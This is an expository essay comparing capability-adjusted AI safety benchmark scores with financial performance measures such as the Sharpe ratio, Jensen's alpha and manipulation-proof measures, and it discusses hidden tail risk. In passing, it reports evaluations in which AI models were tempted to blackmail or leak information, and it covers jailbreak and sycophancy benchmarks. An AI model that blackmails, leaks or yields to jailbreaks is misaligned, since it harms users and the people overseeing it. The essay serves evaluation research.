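# Hidden tail risk in capability-adjusted AI safety scores

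## Risk-adjusted returns and capability-adjusted safety scores

Tail risk is the chance of rare outcomes that are far worse than the usual ones. It has long been hard to measure in investing. A fund that earns a little in most months but has a small chance of losing nearly everything can look skillfully managed for years, because the standard measures of skill use averages and ordinary month-to-month variation. Safety scores for AI models are mostly averages too. A tester gives a model several hundred prompts, grades the answers and reports the share that passed. Some researchers then adjust that share for how capable the model is, much as analysts adjust a fund's return for its risk. This raises the question of whether a model with a good adjusted score could still fail rarely but catastrophically, and whether the measures that finance developed to detect hidden losses would help.

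### How analysts score a fund

A fund's excess return is what it earned above the risk-free rate, the interest on a very safe asset such as short-term government debt. Suppose that rate is 2% a year and a fund returns 11, 3, 7, −1 and 10% over five years. Its excess returns are then 9, 1, 5, −3 and 8%, which average 4%.

Whether 4% is a good result depends on how bumpy the path was. In 1966 the economist William Sharpe proposed dividing the average excess return by its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely numbers scatter around their average:

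$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\bar r_p - r_f}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $\bar r_p$ is the fund's average return, $r_f$ the risk-free rate and $\sigma_p$ the standard deviation. In the example the standard deviation is 5%, so the Sharpe ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, calls the Sharpe ratio the industry standard for risk-adjusted return, but warns that it penalizes upward surprises as much as downward ones. It also assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, and Kidd considers it unsuitable for investments with lopsided returns. Managers can also game the ratio.

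Alpha separates a manager's contribution from the market's. A fund full of shares rises when the whole stock market rises, and nobody needs to pay a manager for that. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, isolated the rest with a regression, which fits a straight line through the fund's excess returns plotted against the market's:

$$r_{p,t} - r_{f,t} = \alpha + \beta\,(r_{m,t} - r_{f,t}) + u_t$$

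The subscript $t$ marks the period and $m$ the market. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the fund moves with the market, $u_t$ is leftover noise, and the intercept $\alpha$ is the part of the average return that market exposure does not explain. If the market's excess returns in the same five years were 15, −3, 11, −7 and 9%, an average of 5%, the fitted slope is exactly 0.5. Market exposure then accounts for 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 percentage points of the fund's 4% average return, and alpha is the remaining 1.5% a year.

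Jensen expected a randomly chosen portfolio, bought and held, to have an alpha of zero. The 115 mutual funds in his study averaged an alpha of −1.1% a year after expenses, according to the summary in McGraw Hill's *Mutual Fund Performance*. He also wanted every alpha to come with a standard error, an estimate of how far chance might have moved it. For the five-year example, the standard error is about 0.95 points. An alpha of 1.5 is therefore about 1.6 standard errors from zero, and five years is too short a record to distinguish this manager's skill from luck.

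The Sharpe ratio comes from a theory in which the mean and standard deviation of returns describe a portfolio completely. Jensen's alpha comes from the capital asset pricing model, which assumes that investors choose between portfolios by expected return and variance alone. A rare, enormous loss therefore affects either measure only through the mean and variance of returns, and only if it occurs during the measurement period.

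### Losses in the tail

Selling put options is the standard way to build up such a loss. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike price, until a set date. The seller collects a fee up front, the premium, and must buy the share at the strike price if the buyer exercises that right. The SEC's *An Introduction to Options*, a bulletin from the US securities regulator, gives an example in which the share trades at 72 dollars, the strike price is 70 dollars, and the premium is 2.20 dollars per share, or 220 dollars for a contract covering 100 shares.

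If the share ends at 75 dollars, the option expires worthless and the seller keeps the 220. If it falls to 60 and the buyer exercises, the seller pays 70 for each share worth 60 and loses 780 dollars after counting the premium. If the share goes to zero, the loss is 6,780 dollars, about thirty times the seller's maximum gain. A seller can also sell an option with a strike price far below the current price, which practitioners call far out of the money. The premium is smaller, but the option expires worthless nearly every time, so a fund that earns its income from such premiums builds a long record of small, regular gains.

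*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines two measures that describe the tail more directly. Value at risk at the 95% level is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. It marks where the worst 5% of cases begin, but does not depend on how large the losses beyond that point are. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss within that worst 5%. For a fund with a 96% chance of gaining 1% and a 4% chance of losing half its money, the value at risk is a gain of 1% and the CVaR is a loss of 39.8%.

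Analysts also use the 90% and 99% levels. For simplicity, the 1999 definitions assume a smooth spread of losses, so they do not cover the fund just described, which has only two possible outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended CVaR to distributions like this one. AI test results need the extension because graders usually award one of a few marks.

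### How capability gets into a safety score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. TruthfulQA, for instance, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and developers often cite it as a test of truthfulness. A model can improve its score by becoming less prone to repeat falsehoods or simply by knowing more.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out to measure how much of such scores is general ability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover mathematics, exam knowledge, common sense and reading. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores across the models had mean 0 and variance 1, which stops a benchmark with a wide spread of marks from dominating. Then they applied principal component analysis, a method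 that finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. That weighted sum is the capability score:

$$C_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

where $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the benchmark's weight. This one number captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results, and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct came out at 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat at −7.56.

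The elaborate weighting probably makes little difference. In the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, one of its authors explained that the method gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well, but suspected that a plain average would lead to very similar conclusions.

The last step was to compute, for each safety benchmark, the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and their capability scores. This statistic compares two rankings. It is 100% when they agree completely and −100% when one reverses the other. For a sense of scale, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They turned every safety score so that higher means safer. Some of their results for chat models:

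| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversations, as a proxy for human preference | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Even treatment across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get past refusals | −31.4% |
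| Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks examined correlated highly with capability. For MT-Bench, a correlation of 78.7% means a model's capability rank accounts for roughly 62% of the variance in its rank on the benchmark. A higher MT-Bench score therefore mostly reflects a bigger or better-trained model rather than better alignment.

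The scoring rule can matter as much as the topic. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Ren and colleagues scored it in two ways on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right.

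These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the pattern may not hold for later ones. A commenter on the post objected that newer models tend to be both more capable and more heavily safety-trained, so a correlation may only reflect when models were released. The commenter also said that a researcher could lower a correlation by choosing models with extra safety training. An author replied, agreeing that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, but defending them as a practical starting point for finding safety problems that scale will not fix.

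*PropensityBench* is a newer data point, and it looks quite different. It measures how readily models acting as agents take risky actions in areas such as cybersecurity. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, near the top on general quality, was among the most prone to risky behavior, while Claude 4 Sonnet did much better than most models rated above it. (This is a Pearson correlation, computed on the scores themselves instead of on ranks.)

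### From correlation to an adjusted score

Ren and colleagues report correlations, but they do not adjust models' scores for capability or rank models by adjusted scores. They were doubtful about metrics that control for capability. Image recognition researchers had proposed such metrics years earlier, and follow-up work drifted back to scores that rise with capability. Ren and colleagues preferred benchmarks on which extra capability does not help.

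Still, the further step is short. Fit a line that predicts safety scores from capability scores across a panel of models, and subtract the prediction from each model's actual score:

$$r_i = S_i - (a + b\,C_i)$$

The capability-adjusted safety score, which some researchers call a residualized score, is the residual $r_i = S_i - (a + bC_i)$. Here $S_i$ is model $i$'s safety score, $C_i$ is its capability score, and $a$ and $b$ are the intercept and slope of the fitted line. In an invented example, the fitted line is 0.70 + 0.02$C$. A strong model with a capability score of 4 has a predicted safety score of 0.78, so if it scores 0.84, its residual is +0.06. A weaker model with a capability score of −3 has a predicted safety score of 0.64. If it scores 0.74, its residual is +0.10, and it ranks above the strong model on the adjusted score despite passing fewer safety tests.

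Adjusting for capability changes the ranking of models more when the slope of safety against capability is steeper. In *PropensityBench*, safety hardly varies with capability, so every model gets nearly the same predicted score and the ranking by residuals stays close to the ranking by raw scores. The order can change a great deal on a benchmark like ETHICS, where safety varies more with capability.

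Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, use a version that works on ranks. Their capability measure is the average of standardized results on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They replace each model's safety score and capability score with its position in the panel, giving tied models the average of the positions they share, and then regress one set of ranks on the other:

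$$e_i = R(S_i) - \big(a + b\,R(C_i)\big)$$

$R$ stands for the rank. To compare two safety measures, they correlate the residuals for both, which gives the agreement that shared dependence on capability does not explain. The largest such correlation, +0.72 across 19 models, was between AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks, and a separate set of forbidden requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result is reassuring about the two tests but provides little evidence about safety in general.

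Their data also give a reason to look at residuals, because models of similar capability in a larger panel differed enormously in safety. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail or leak, the more capable models refrained in anywhere from 1% to 100% of decisions. Under jailbreak templates, safety scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability therefore leaves much of the variation in safety unexplained, and the adjusted score can measure what remains.

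Wang and colleagues caution that their adjustment may leave some capability in the residuals, because MMLU and GPQA test static knowledge and leave out tool use and planning. Small panels can also mislead. Across their first seven models, one safety measure seemed to trade off against another, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The rank version can miss changes in the tail, because the lowest-scoring model on a panel keeps the same rank even if it gets much worse.

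### Why a residual resembles alpha

A capability-adjusted safety score is closer to Jensen's alpha than to the better-known Sharpe ratio. Alpha is a fund's average return minus the part that its market exposure predicts, and a residualized safety score is a model's average result minus the part that its capability predicts. Neither formula divides by volatility. Kidd describes a form of the information ratio that divides residual return by residual risk, which for the five-year fund above is 1.5 divided by about 1.8, or roughly 0.8. The adjusted safety score has no such denominator, so a model with erratic behavior and a model with steady behavior get the same residual if their averages and capability scores match.

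The analogy to alpha is limited because the safety regression compares models only with each other. Jensen ran a separate regression for each fund over many periods, which gave each fund its own slope and an alpha that can be good or bad by an outside standard. He stressed that he wanted an absolute measure rather than a ranking. The safety regression runs once across all the models, with one data point per model and a shared slope. The residuals from a fitted line with an intercept always sum to zero, so unless every model falls exactly on the line, some model scores above average however dangerous the whole group is. Adding or removing a few models can also shift every score. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking was −0.44 in their original 21 models and −0.16 in 40, although the uncertainty was wide enough that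 the true change could be zero.

A severe failure is a model output or action whose harm is orders of magnitude above that of an ordinary failed test item. Let $p_i$ be the probability that model $i$ produces at least one severe failure over a stated amount of use. The concern about tails then raises two questions. Can a model have both a high residual $r_i$ and a high $p_i$? If two models differ only in $p_i$, will their residuals differ noticeably?

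## Theory: how selling tail risk raises a Sharpe ratio

A fund can have a high Sharpe ratio and a real chance of disaster. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) worked out which portfolio has the highest possible Sharpe ratio when a manager can trade options on a market index but can't predict the index. Under the usual model of option prices, that portfolio makes modest profits most of the time and occasionally crashes.

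Part of the reason is that the Sharpe ratio treats large gains as risk. If the five-year fund in the last section had an excess return of 19% in its first year instead of 9%, its average would rise from 4% to 6%. But its standard deviation would rise from 5% to 8.4%, so its Sharpe ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.72. A manager who cared only about the ratio would prefer not to have those extra 10 points, and can use options to sell such gains in advance. A call option on an index gives its buyer the right to buy the index at the strike price, so someone who owns the index and sells a call on it collects a premium now and gives up any gain above the strike.

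### True and risk-neutral probabilities

The derivation starts from a list of possible states of the market at the end of the period. The true probability of state $i$, $p_i$, is how likely it is to happen. Its risk-neutral probability, $\hat p_i$, is today's price of a contract that pays 1 dollar if the state happens and nothing otherwise, plus interest up to the payment date. The risk-neutral probabilities add up to 1 because a person who holds one contract for every state is certain to receive exactly 1 dollar.

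If investors did not mind risk, the two probabilities would be equal. But most people value an extra dollar more in a crash, when they are poorer, than in a boom. They pay more than the true odds justify for crash insurance, and less for a claim on a boom. Here is an invented market with three states:

| State | True probability | Risk-neutral probability | Index, excess return | Best portfolio, excess return |
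|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 10% | 20% | −30% | −39% |
| Ordinary year | 60% | 60% | 0% | 6% |
| Boom | 30% | 20% | 30% | 21% |

If we ignore interest, a dollar of crash insurance costs 20 cents in this market and pays out 10 cents on average. The seller keeps the difference in the long run, and the best portfolio in the last column includes selling this insurance.

### The portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio

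Leverage, which means borrowing to take a larger position, multiplies a fund's average excess return and its standard deviation by the same factor, so it does not change the Sharpe ratio. Goetzmann and colleagues could therefore fix the average excess return at any positive level $\bar x$ and look for the portfolio with the smallest variance.

The manager also faces a budget constraint. Excess returns are already net of interest, so a pattern of excess returns $x_i$ must be worth zero at market prices, or $\sum_i \hat p_i x_i = 0$. Minimizing the variance under these two conditions gives the return in each state:

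$$x_i^* = \bar x + \frac{\bar x}{S_*^2}\left(1 - \frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}\right)$$

and the square of the highest possible Sharpe ratio:

$$S_*^2 = \sum_i \frac{\hat p_i^2}{p_i} - 1$$

The portfolio's return in a state depends only on the ratio $\hat p_i/p_i$, which measures how overpriced a claim on that state is. The portfolio sells claims whose ratio is above 1, and it earns less than its average return if one of those states happens and more if the ratio is below 1. The square of the maximum Sharpe ratio is the variance of $\hat p_i/p_i$ across states. If prices matched the true odds everywhere, the variance would be zero and no portfolio would earn a premium.

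In the three-state market the sum is 0.04/0.1 + 0.36/0.6 + 0.04/0.3 = 1.133, so the highest Sharpe ratio is the square root of 0.133, or 0.365. The index averages 6% with a standard deviation of 18%, a Sharpe ratio of 0.333. The portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio also averages 6%. It earns 9 points less than the index in a boom and loses 9 points more in a crash, and in exchange earns 6% in ordinary years, when the index earns nothing.

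The formula also shows why the two tails differ. The ratio $\hat p_i/p_i$ cannot fall below zero, so the portfolio's gains cannot exceed $\bar x + \bar x/S_*^2$. The formula sets no limit on its losses, because crash insurance can be overpriced by any factor.

Whether the left tail is long depends on those prices. In the standard model, where index returns follow a lognormal distribution, the ratio grows without limit as the index falls. Goetzmann and colleagues also tried a log-Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. With that distribution, the ratio levels off at both ends, so the best portfolio has a maximum possible loss and a maximum possible gain. The long left tail therefore comes from the Sharpe ratio combined with insurance that is more overpriced the worse the crash.

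### How much the manager gains

In their main numerical example, Goetzmann and colleagues assumed lognormal returns, an expected index return of 15% a year, an interest rate of 5% and a volatility of 15%. Under these assumptions, the index alone has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Selling 0.843 calls for each unit of the index, with a strike price about 1% above the index's starting level, raises the ratio to 0.731.

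Adding a second strike raises the Sharpe ratio only slightly. The best combination sells 0.77 calls at a strike 12% above the index's starting level and 2.58 puts at a strike 12% below it, for a Sharpe ratio of 0.743. Once the index is below the lower strike, this portfolio loses $3.58 for every further dollar the index loses. The maximum with options at every possible strike is 0.748, so a single call strike achieves 86% of the possible gain, and the call and put together achieve 96%. The exact strike also has little effect, and options with strikes close to the current price are easy to trade.

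The portfolio with the Sharpe ratio of 0.748 beats the index only in a middle range of outcomes. It falls behind when the index gains more than about 25%, and its excess return cannot exceed about 31%. By the formula above, it loses about 43% of its value when the index falls 20%, and all of its value when the index falls 30%. In this model, the index falls by 20% or more in about one year in 125, and by 30% or more in about one year in 2,100.

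An investor who took the 0.748 at face value would credit the manager with nearly 2 percentage points of extra return a year, even though the manager has no skill. But the improvement is modest, about 19% here and only 6% when the market's expected return above the interest rate is 5% instead of 10%. With monthly returns, the index's Sharpe ratio rises only from 0.192 to 0.194. Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011), in *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, found a similarly small gain for the S&P 500, where optimal option trading raises the monthly ratio from 0.117 to 0.118.

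A longer reporting interval gives a manager more room to manipulate the Sharpe ratio. Goetzmann and colleagues describe a fund with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.6 that discards any return large enough to lower its score. The fund would discard about 5% of what it earns if it were scored on monthly returns, and over 60% if it were scored on annual returns.

These modest gains assume that option prices reflect the index's true volatility. Guasoni and colleagues note that S&P 500 options usually cost more than the true volatility justifies. They show that if options are priced for a volatility 20% above the true one, the best option position, after hedging out the index, has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.34 per period, even when the periods are very short. The corresponding monthly figure for fairly priced S&P 500 options is 0.013. Selling options can therefore raise the true Sharpe ratio substantially,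 but mainly because buyers overpay.

### Records without a crash

All of these figures use the true mean and standard deviation. Investors see only a record, and a short record may contain no crash.

In the three-state market, the chance of six years without a crash is $0.9^6$, or 53%. Suppose those six years are four ordinary years and two booms. The index then has an average excess return of 10% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.65, while the best portfolio has an average of 11% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.42. The portfolio's true Sharpe ratio is about 10% higher than the index's, but on this record it appears more than twice as high. A crash would have caused the portfolio's worst loss and most of its variance, so leaving it out raises the measured average return and lowers the measured standard deviation.

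Economists call this a peso problem. Mexico had pegged its peso to the dollar for more than 20 years, yet in the early 1970s Mexican bank deposits paid much more interest than American ones. To anyone studying only those years, the extra interest would have looked like profit without risk. In 1976 the government let the currency float, and it fell by 46%. The extra interest had compensated depositors for that risk. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) applies the term to prices that reflect an unlikely but extreme outcome and so make a market look flawed when it may be working properly.

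In *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2008) tested this on the carry trade, a popular strategy of borrowing in a currency with a low interest rate and lending in one with a high rate. The trade had a substantially higher Sharpe ratio than the US stock market, and ordinary measures of risk could not explain its profits. They compared it with a version that included options to limit losses from a large currency move. After adjustment for risk, the average profit on the protected version was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that the unprotected trade was earning a premium for bearing the risk of a rare event that had not occurred in their data.

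They also estimated that the loss in that event would be fairly moderate. The premium is large because the loss would come when investors badly need the money. Steady profits without a crash can therefore be a sign of hidden risk, but they do not indicate how large the loss would be.

Goetzmann and colleagues suspect that peso problems may be everywhere in an industry that rewards high Sharpe ratios, since managers who sell tail risk will tend to rank near the top until a crash. A safety benchmark is also a short record, so a test with a few hundred prompts will almost always miss a severe failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts. But the theory does not show that AI developers have a similar incentive. A fund manager gets a premium for taking on tail risk, whereas a developer gains from a rare failure only if its cause also raises the average score.

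### Three routes to manipulation

In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, a follow-up to their earlier work together, Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007) showed that managers can substantially inflate popular performance measures even when trading is expensive. They also proposed a measure that resists manipulation. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (Maillard, 2017) lists their three routes to manipulation: changing the distribution of returns, trading in response to past results, and inducing estimation error.

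Selling options changes the distribution of an investor's returns. Maillard explains that the premiums from puts far out of the money raise the average return without adding much to the variance. The option seller's Sharpe ratio would be higher even if it were calculated from the true probabilities, so the increase does not depend on luck or a short record.

A manager who trades in response to past results exploits the fact that the Sharpe ratio pools a whole period as if the fund had followed one steady strategy. Suppose a fund is partway through its measurement period, with an average excess return so far of $\bar x_h$ and a Sharpe ratio so far of $S_h$. Goetzmann and colleagues show that the manager should hold the best portfolio from now on, with just enough leverage to aim for an average excess return of

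$$\bar x_f^* = \bar x_h\,\frac{1 + 1/S_h^2}{1 + 1/S_*^2}$$

This holds if the average so far is positive. If it is zero or negative, the manager should use as much leverage as possible. For a fund with a volatility of 15% so far and a best available Sharpe ratio of 0.6, the rule works out as follows:

| Average excess return so far | Average to aim for from now on |
|---|---|
| −2% | As high as leverage allows |
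| 2% | 30.3% |
| 6% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 14% | 8.0% |

After a bad start, large later returns outweigh the early ones. If 40% of the period has passed at a loss, the manager can still expect a Sharpe ratio of about 0.43 for the whole period, however large the loss was. After a good start, a big position would mostly make returns more variable. The rule does not benefit the investor, because the market's prospects are the same in every row.

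*Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) gives an example without options. Each quarter, a stock has a 60% chance of rising 10% and otherwise falls 10%, and the interest rate is zero. To get the highest Sharpe ratio over a year, the manager starts with 109% of the fund's money in the stock. This allocation drops to 79% after a gain and rises to 148% after a loss. After three losses in a row, it reaches 314%.

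This raises the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.394 for simply holding the stock to 0.421, with the same expected return of 8.2%. After four good quarters, the fund is up 32% and the stock is up 46%. After four bad quarters, the fund is down 59% and the stock is down 34%. The manager has created an option seller's payoff purely by trading. An investor with a constant attitude to proportional risk would keep the same fraction of their money in the stock throughout, because past quarters don't help predict the next one.

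Some mutual funds may behave this way. Brown, Harlow and Starks found in 1996 that funds took more risk after a poor first half of the year, but later studies disputed the finding. Cvitanić and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, that managers who have fallen behind take more risk to catch up with competitors.

Inducing estimation error means choosing a strategy whose track record is likely to be misleading. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes a manager who sells one-month options far out of the money and keeps everything else in risk-free assets. If the options expire worthless, the fund shows a profit with no variation, and its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

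The strategy can produce a high Sharpe ratio even if it loses money on average. The last section described a fund with a 96% chance of gaining 1% and a 4% chance of losing half its money. If those are monthly excess returns, the fund loses 1.04% a month on average. It still has a 61% chance of twelve straight gains of 1%, which would give it an infinite Sharpe ratio for the year.

### Alpha and leverage

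Alpha has a weakness that the Sharpe ratio does not. If a manager borrows to multiply every position by $L$, each term in Jensen's regression grows by the same factor:

$$L(r_{p,t} - r_{f,t}) = L\alpha + L\beta\,(r_{m,t} - r_{f,t}) + L u_t$$

The five-year fund with an alpha of 1.5% a year would have an alpha of 3% at double leverage, with no change in what the manager knows or buys. Leverage cannot create alpha from nothing, since twice zero is zero, but selling options supplies a positive alpha to start with. For the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio, Goetzmann and colleagues derive

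$$\alpha_* = \bar x\left(1 - \frac{S_B^2}{S_*^2}\right)$$

where $S_B$ is the Sharpe ratio of the index. In the three-state market this comes to 1% a year. Double leverage makes it 2%, and also turns the 39% loss in a crash into a 78% loss.

In practice, lenders and risk limits cap the leverage. Guasoni and colleagues calculated that a manager who trades fairly priced S&P 500 options, and must keep residual risk below 10% a year, can reach an alpha of at most 0.46% a year. With monthly data, that alpha would take about 1,803 years to become statistically significant. The information ratio described earlier removes the effect of leverage by dividing alpha by residual risk, since leverage multiplies both by the same factor. A capability-adjusted safety score resembles alpha but is harder to inflate, because a developer cannot double a pass rate by borrowing and the rate cannot exceed 100%.

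If the data contain no crash, neither the standard error nor the information ratio shows the risk of one. In the six crash-free years, the best portfolio earned 6% whenever the index earned 0% and 21% whenever the index earned 30%. Jensen's regression fits those points perfectly, with a beta of 0.5 and an alpha of 6% a year, six times the true value. The fit is perfect only because there are just two kinds of year, but it makes the standard error zero and the information ratio infinite. The fitted line predicts that the portfolio would lose 9% in a crash that cuts the index by 30%, when it would actually lose 39%.

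## Theory: what a manipulation-proof performance measure guarantees

Selling options can raise a fund's Sharpe ratio even when the manager has no skill. Ingersoll, Welch and their co-authors worked out when a measure can avoid this weakness and what form it must take. That form resembles an average of power utility over the fund's past returns. Utility measures how much an investor values an outcome, and power utility is a family of utility formulas in which losses count for more than gains of the same size.

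### From four requirements to a formula

Rácz lists four requirements for a manipulation-proof performance measure. It must give every fund a single number, so that an investor can rank any two funds. It must depend on percentage returns, not on the fund's size in dollars. A manager must be able to raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, usually a broad market index, if and only if the manager has special information. Finally, the measure must fit the standard theory of market equilibrium, in which prices leave ordinary investors content to hold the benchmark.

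Let $g_t$ be the fund's growth in month $t$ relative to the risk-free asset, so that 1.01 means the fund finished 1% ahead. The requirements narrow down how a score can depend on the $g_t$:

- It must increase with each $g_t$. Otherwise a manager who found a free profit would get no credit for it.
- It must be concave, which means that a 10% gain adds less than a 10% loss takes away. Without this, a manager could raise the score by borrowing more or by adding pure gambles.
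- It must be a sum with one term per month, each depending only on that month's return. If a bad start made later gains more valuable, as it does with the Sharpe ratio, the manager could profit from changing the fund's risk halfway through.
- Each term must be a power of $g_t$. Power utility describes an investor with a constant attitude to proportional risk, who has no reason to leave the benchmark after good or bad results.

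An investor would ideally average utility over everything that could happen in a month, but nobody observes that. The measure averages over the months that did happen:

$$\hat\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right)$$

This is the manipulation-proof performance measure, or MPPM. $T$ is the number of periods in the record, and $\Delta t$ is the length of each period in years (1/12 for monthly data). $r_t$ is the fund's return in period $t$, $r_{f,t}$ is the risk-free rate, and $g_t$ is the ratio in square brackets. $\rho$ is relative risk aversion, which sets how heavily losses count. The formula is undefined at $\rho = 1$, where the average logarithm of $g_t$ replaces it.

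The logarithm and the division in front turn average utility into an annual rate without changing how funds rank. A fund with an MPPM of 3% is worth as much to this investor as a safe asset that pays 3 percentage points a year more than the risk-free rate, with continuous compounding. According to Maillard, the rating firm Morningstar uses nearly the same formula, with a risk aversion of 3, to compare funds.

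### What the guarantee assumes about the market

The true and risk-neutral probabilities from the last section, $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$, show when the guarantee holds. An uninformed investor chooses growth $g_i$ in each state $i$ to maximize average power utility, subject to the budget $\sum_i \hat p_i g_i = 1$. At the best choice, $g_i^{-\rho}$ is proportional to $\hat p_i/p_i$. If $b_i$ is the benchmark's growth, the benchmark is therefore the best choice only if

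$$\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i} = k\, b_i^{-\rho}$$

for some constant $k$. In words, crash insurance must be overpriced by exactly as much as an investor with risk aversion $\rho$ would accept. The standard model of option prices, with lognormal index returns, meets this condition if

$$\rho = \frac{\ln E(1+r_b) - \ln(1+r_f)}{\mathrm{Var}[\ln(1+r_b)]}$$

where $r_b$ is the benchmark's return. For the market in Goetzmann and colleagues' main example, this is 0.10/0.0225, or about 4.4.

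The invented three-state market nearly meets this condition. With $\rho$ at 1.77, the value at which an investor would put exactly all their money in the index, the index has a true MPPM of 3.05% a year. The portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio, which loses 39% in a crash, has an MPPM of 2.74%. The MPPM reverses the Sharpe ranking, as its designers intended. Option prices in this market do not follow the required curve exactly, so an uninformed manager can still raise the score, but only to 3.07%.

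Choosing the wrong $\rho$ does more damage. If the assessor sets $\rho$ to 3 in the same market, the index scores 0.93%, and an uninformed manager can raise this to 1.82% by moving about 40% of the fund into cash. Assessors usually pick a value between 2 and 4, which Rácz notes corresponds to holding between 1.75 and 0.75 times the benchmark. The guarantee also requires that past returns do not help predict market returns. If option buyers overpay by more than the condition allows, as Guasoni and colleagues say they usually do for S&P 500 options, a manager with no information can raise the true MPPM by selling a few options. The investor also gains from this, but it is not evidence of skill.

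The guarantee does not cover misreporting. Some managers smooth their returns by spreading gains and losses over several reporting periods, so that the fund looks less volatile than it is. Rácz writes that smoothing cannot improve the score, but it can, because any concave measure, including the MPPM, rewards a smoother record. Suppose a fund finishes 10% ahead of the risk-free rate in one month and 10% behind in the next. With $\rho = 3$, its MPPM is −18.0% a year. If the manager instead reports two equal months that compound to the same final value, the score rises to −6.0%.

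### A fund that has not crashed yet

Suppose a fund beats the risk-free rate by 1% a month with probability 0.99 and falls 60% behind it with probability 0.01. Its average excess return is positive, at 0.39% a month. With risk aversion 3 the exponent in the formula is −2, so the true average inside the logarithm is

$$0.99 \times 1.01^{-2} + 0.01 \times 0.40^{-2} = 0.9705 + 0.0625 = 1.0330$$

The logarithm of 1.0330 is 0.0325. Multiplying by 12 and dividing by −2 gives an MPPM of about −19.5% a year. One crash outweighs about 266 good months on this utility scale, and the fund has only 99 good months for every crash.

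An assessor with five years of monthly data sees one of these records:

| Crashes in 60 months | Probability | Measured MPPM, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 11.9% |
| One | 33% | −39.5% |
| Two | 10% | −87.0% |
| Three or more | 2% | −131% or lower |

(Continuous compounding allows rates below −100%.) The average score over all possible records is −18.2%, close to the true value. The small gap arises because the score takes the logarithm of an average, and only the average is an unbiased estimate. So the guarantee holds in expectation, but more than half of such funds would finish five years with a score of 11.9%, well above the score of an honest fund that earned a steady 5% over the risk-free rate.

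Greater risk aversion does not help the measure detect a crash that is missing from the data. The fund's true MPPM is −6.2% with $\rho = 2$ and −44.3% with $\rho = 4$, but the measured value without a crash is 11.9% in both cases, because every month has the same return and there is no variation to penalize. The same limit applies to any function averaged over observed results, including AI safety test results that contain no severe failure.

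The chance of seeing no crash falls slowly as the record lengthens, to 30% after ten years and 9% after twenty. If the crash had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each month instead of 1 in 100, 94% of five-year records would contain none. The true MPPM would then be +8.7%, because an investor with risk aversion 3 would accept so rare a loss in return for the monthly gains. Even with perfect data, therefore, a strategy with a known chance of losing 60% can have a good MPPM.

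### How large the penalty for tail risk is

For normally distributed returns, the MPPM equals the expected excess return minus $\rho\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma$ is volatility. Maillard calls this subtracted term the cost of risk and calculates how much it grows when returns are lopsided or have fat tails. Skewness measures lopsidedness and is negative when the extreme outcomes are mostly losses. Excess kurtosis measures how much fatter the tails are than those of a normal distribution.

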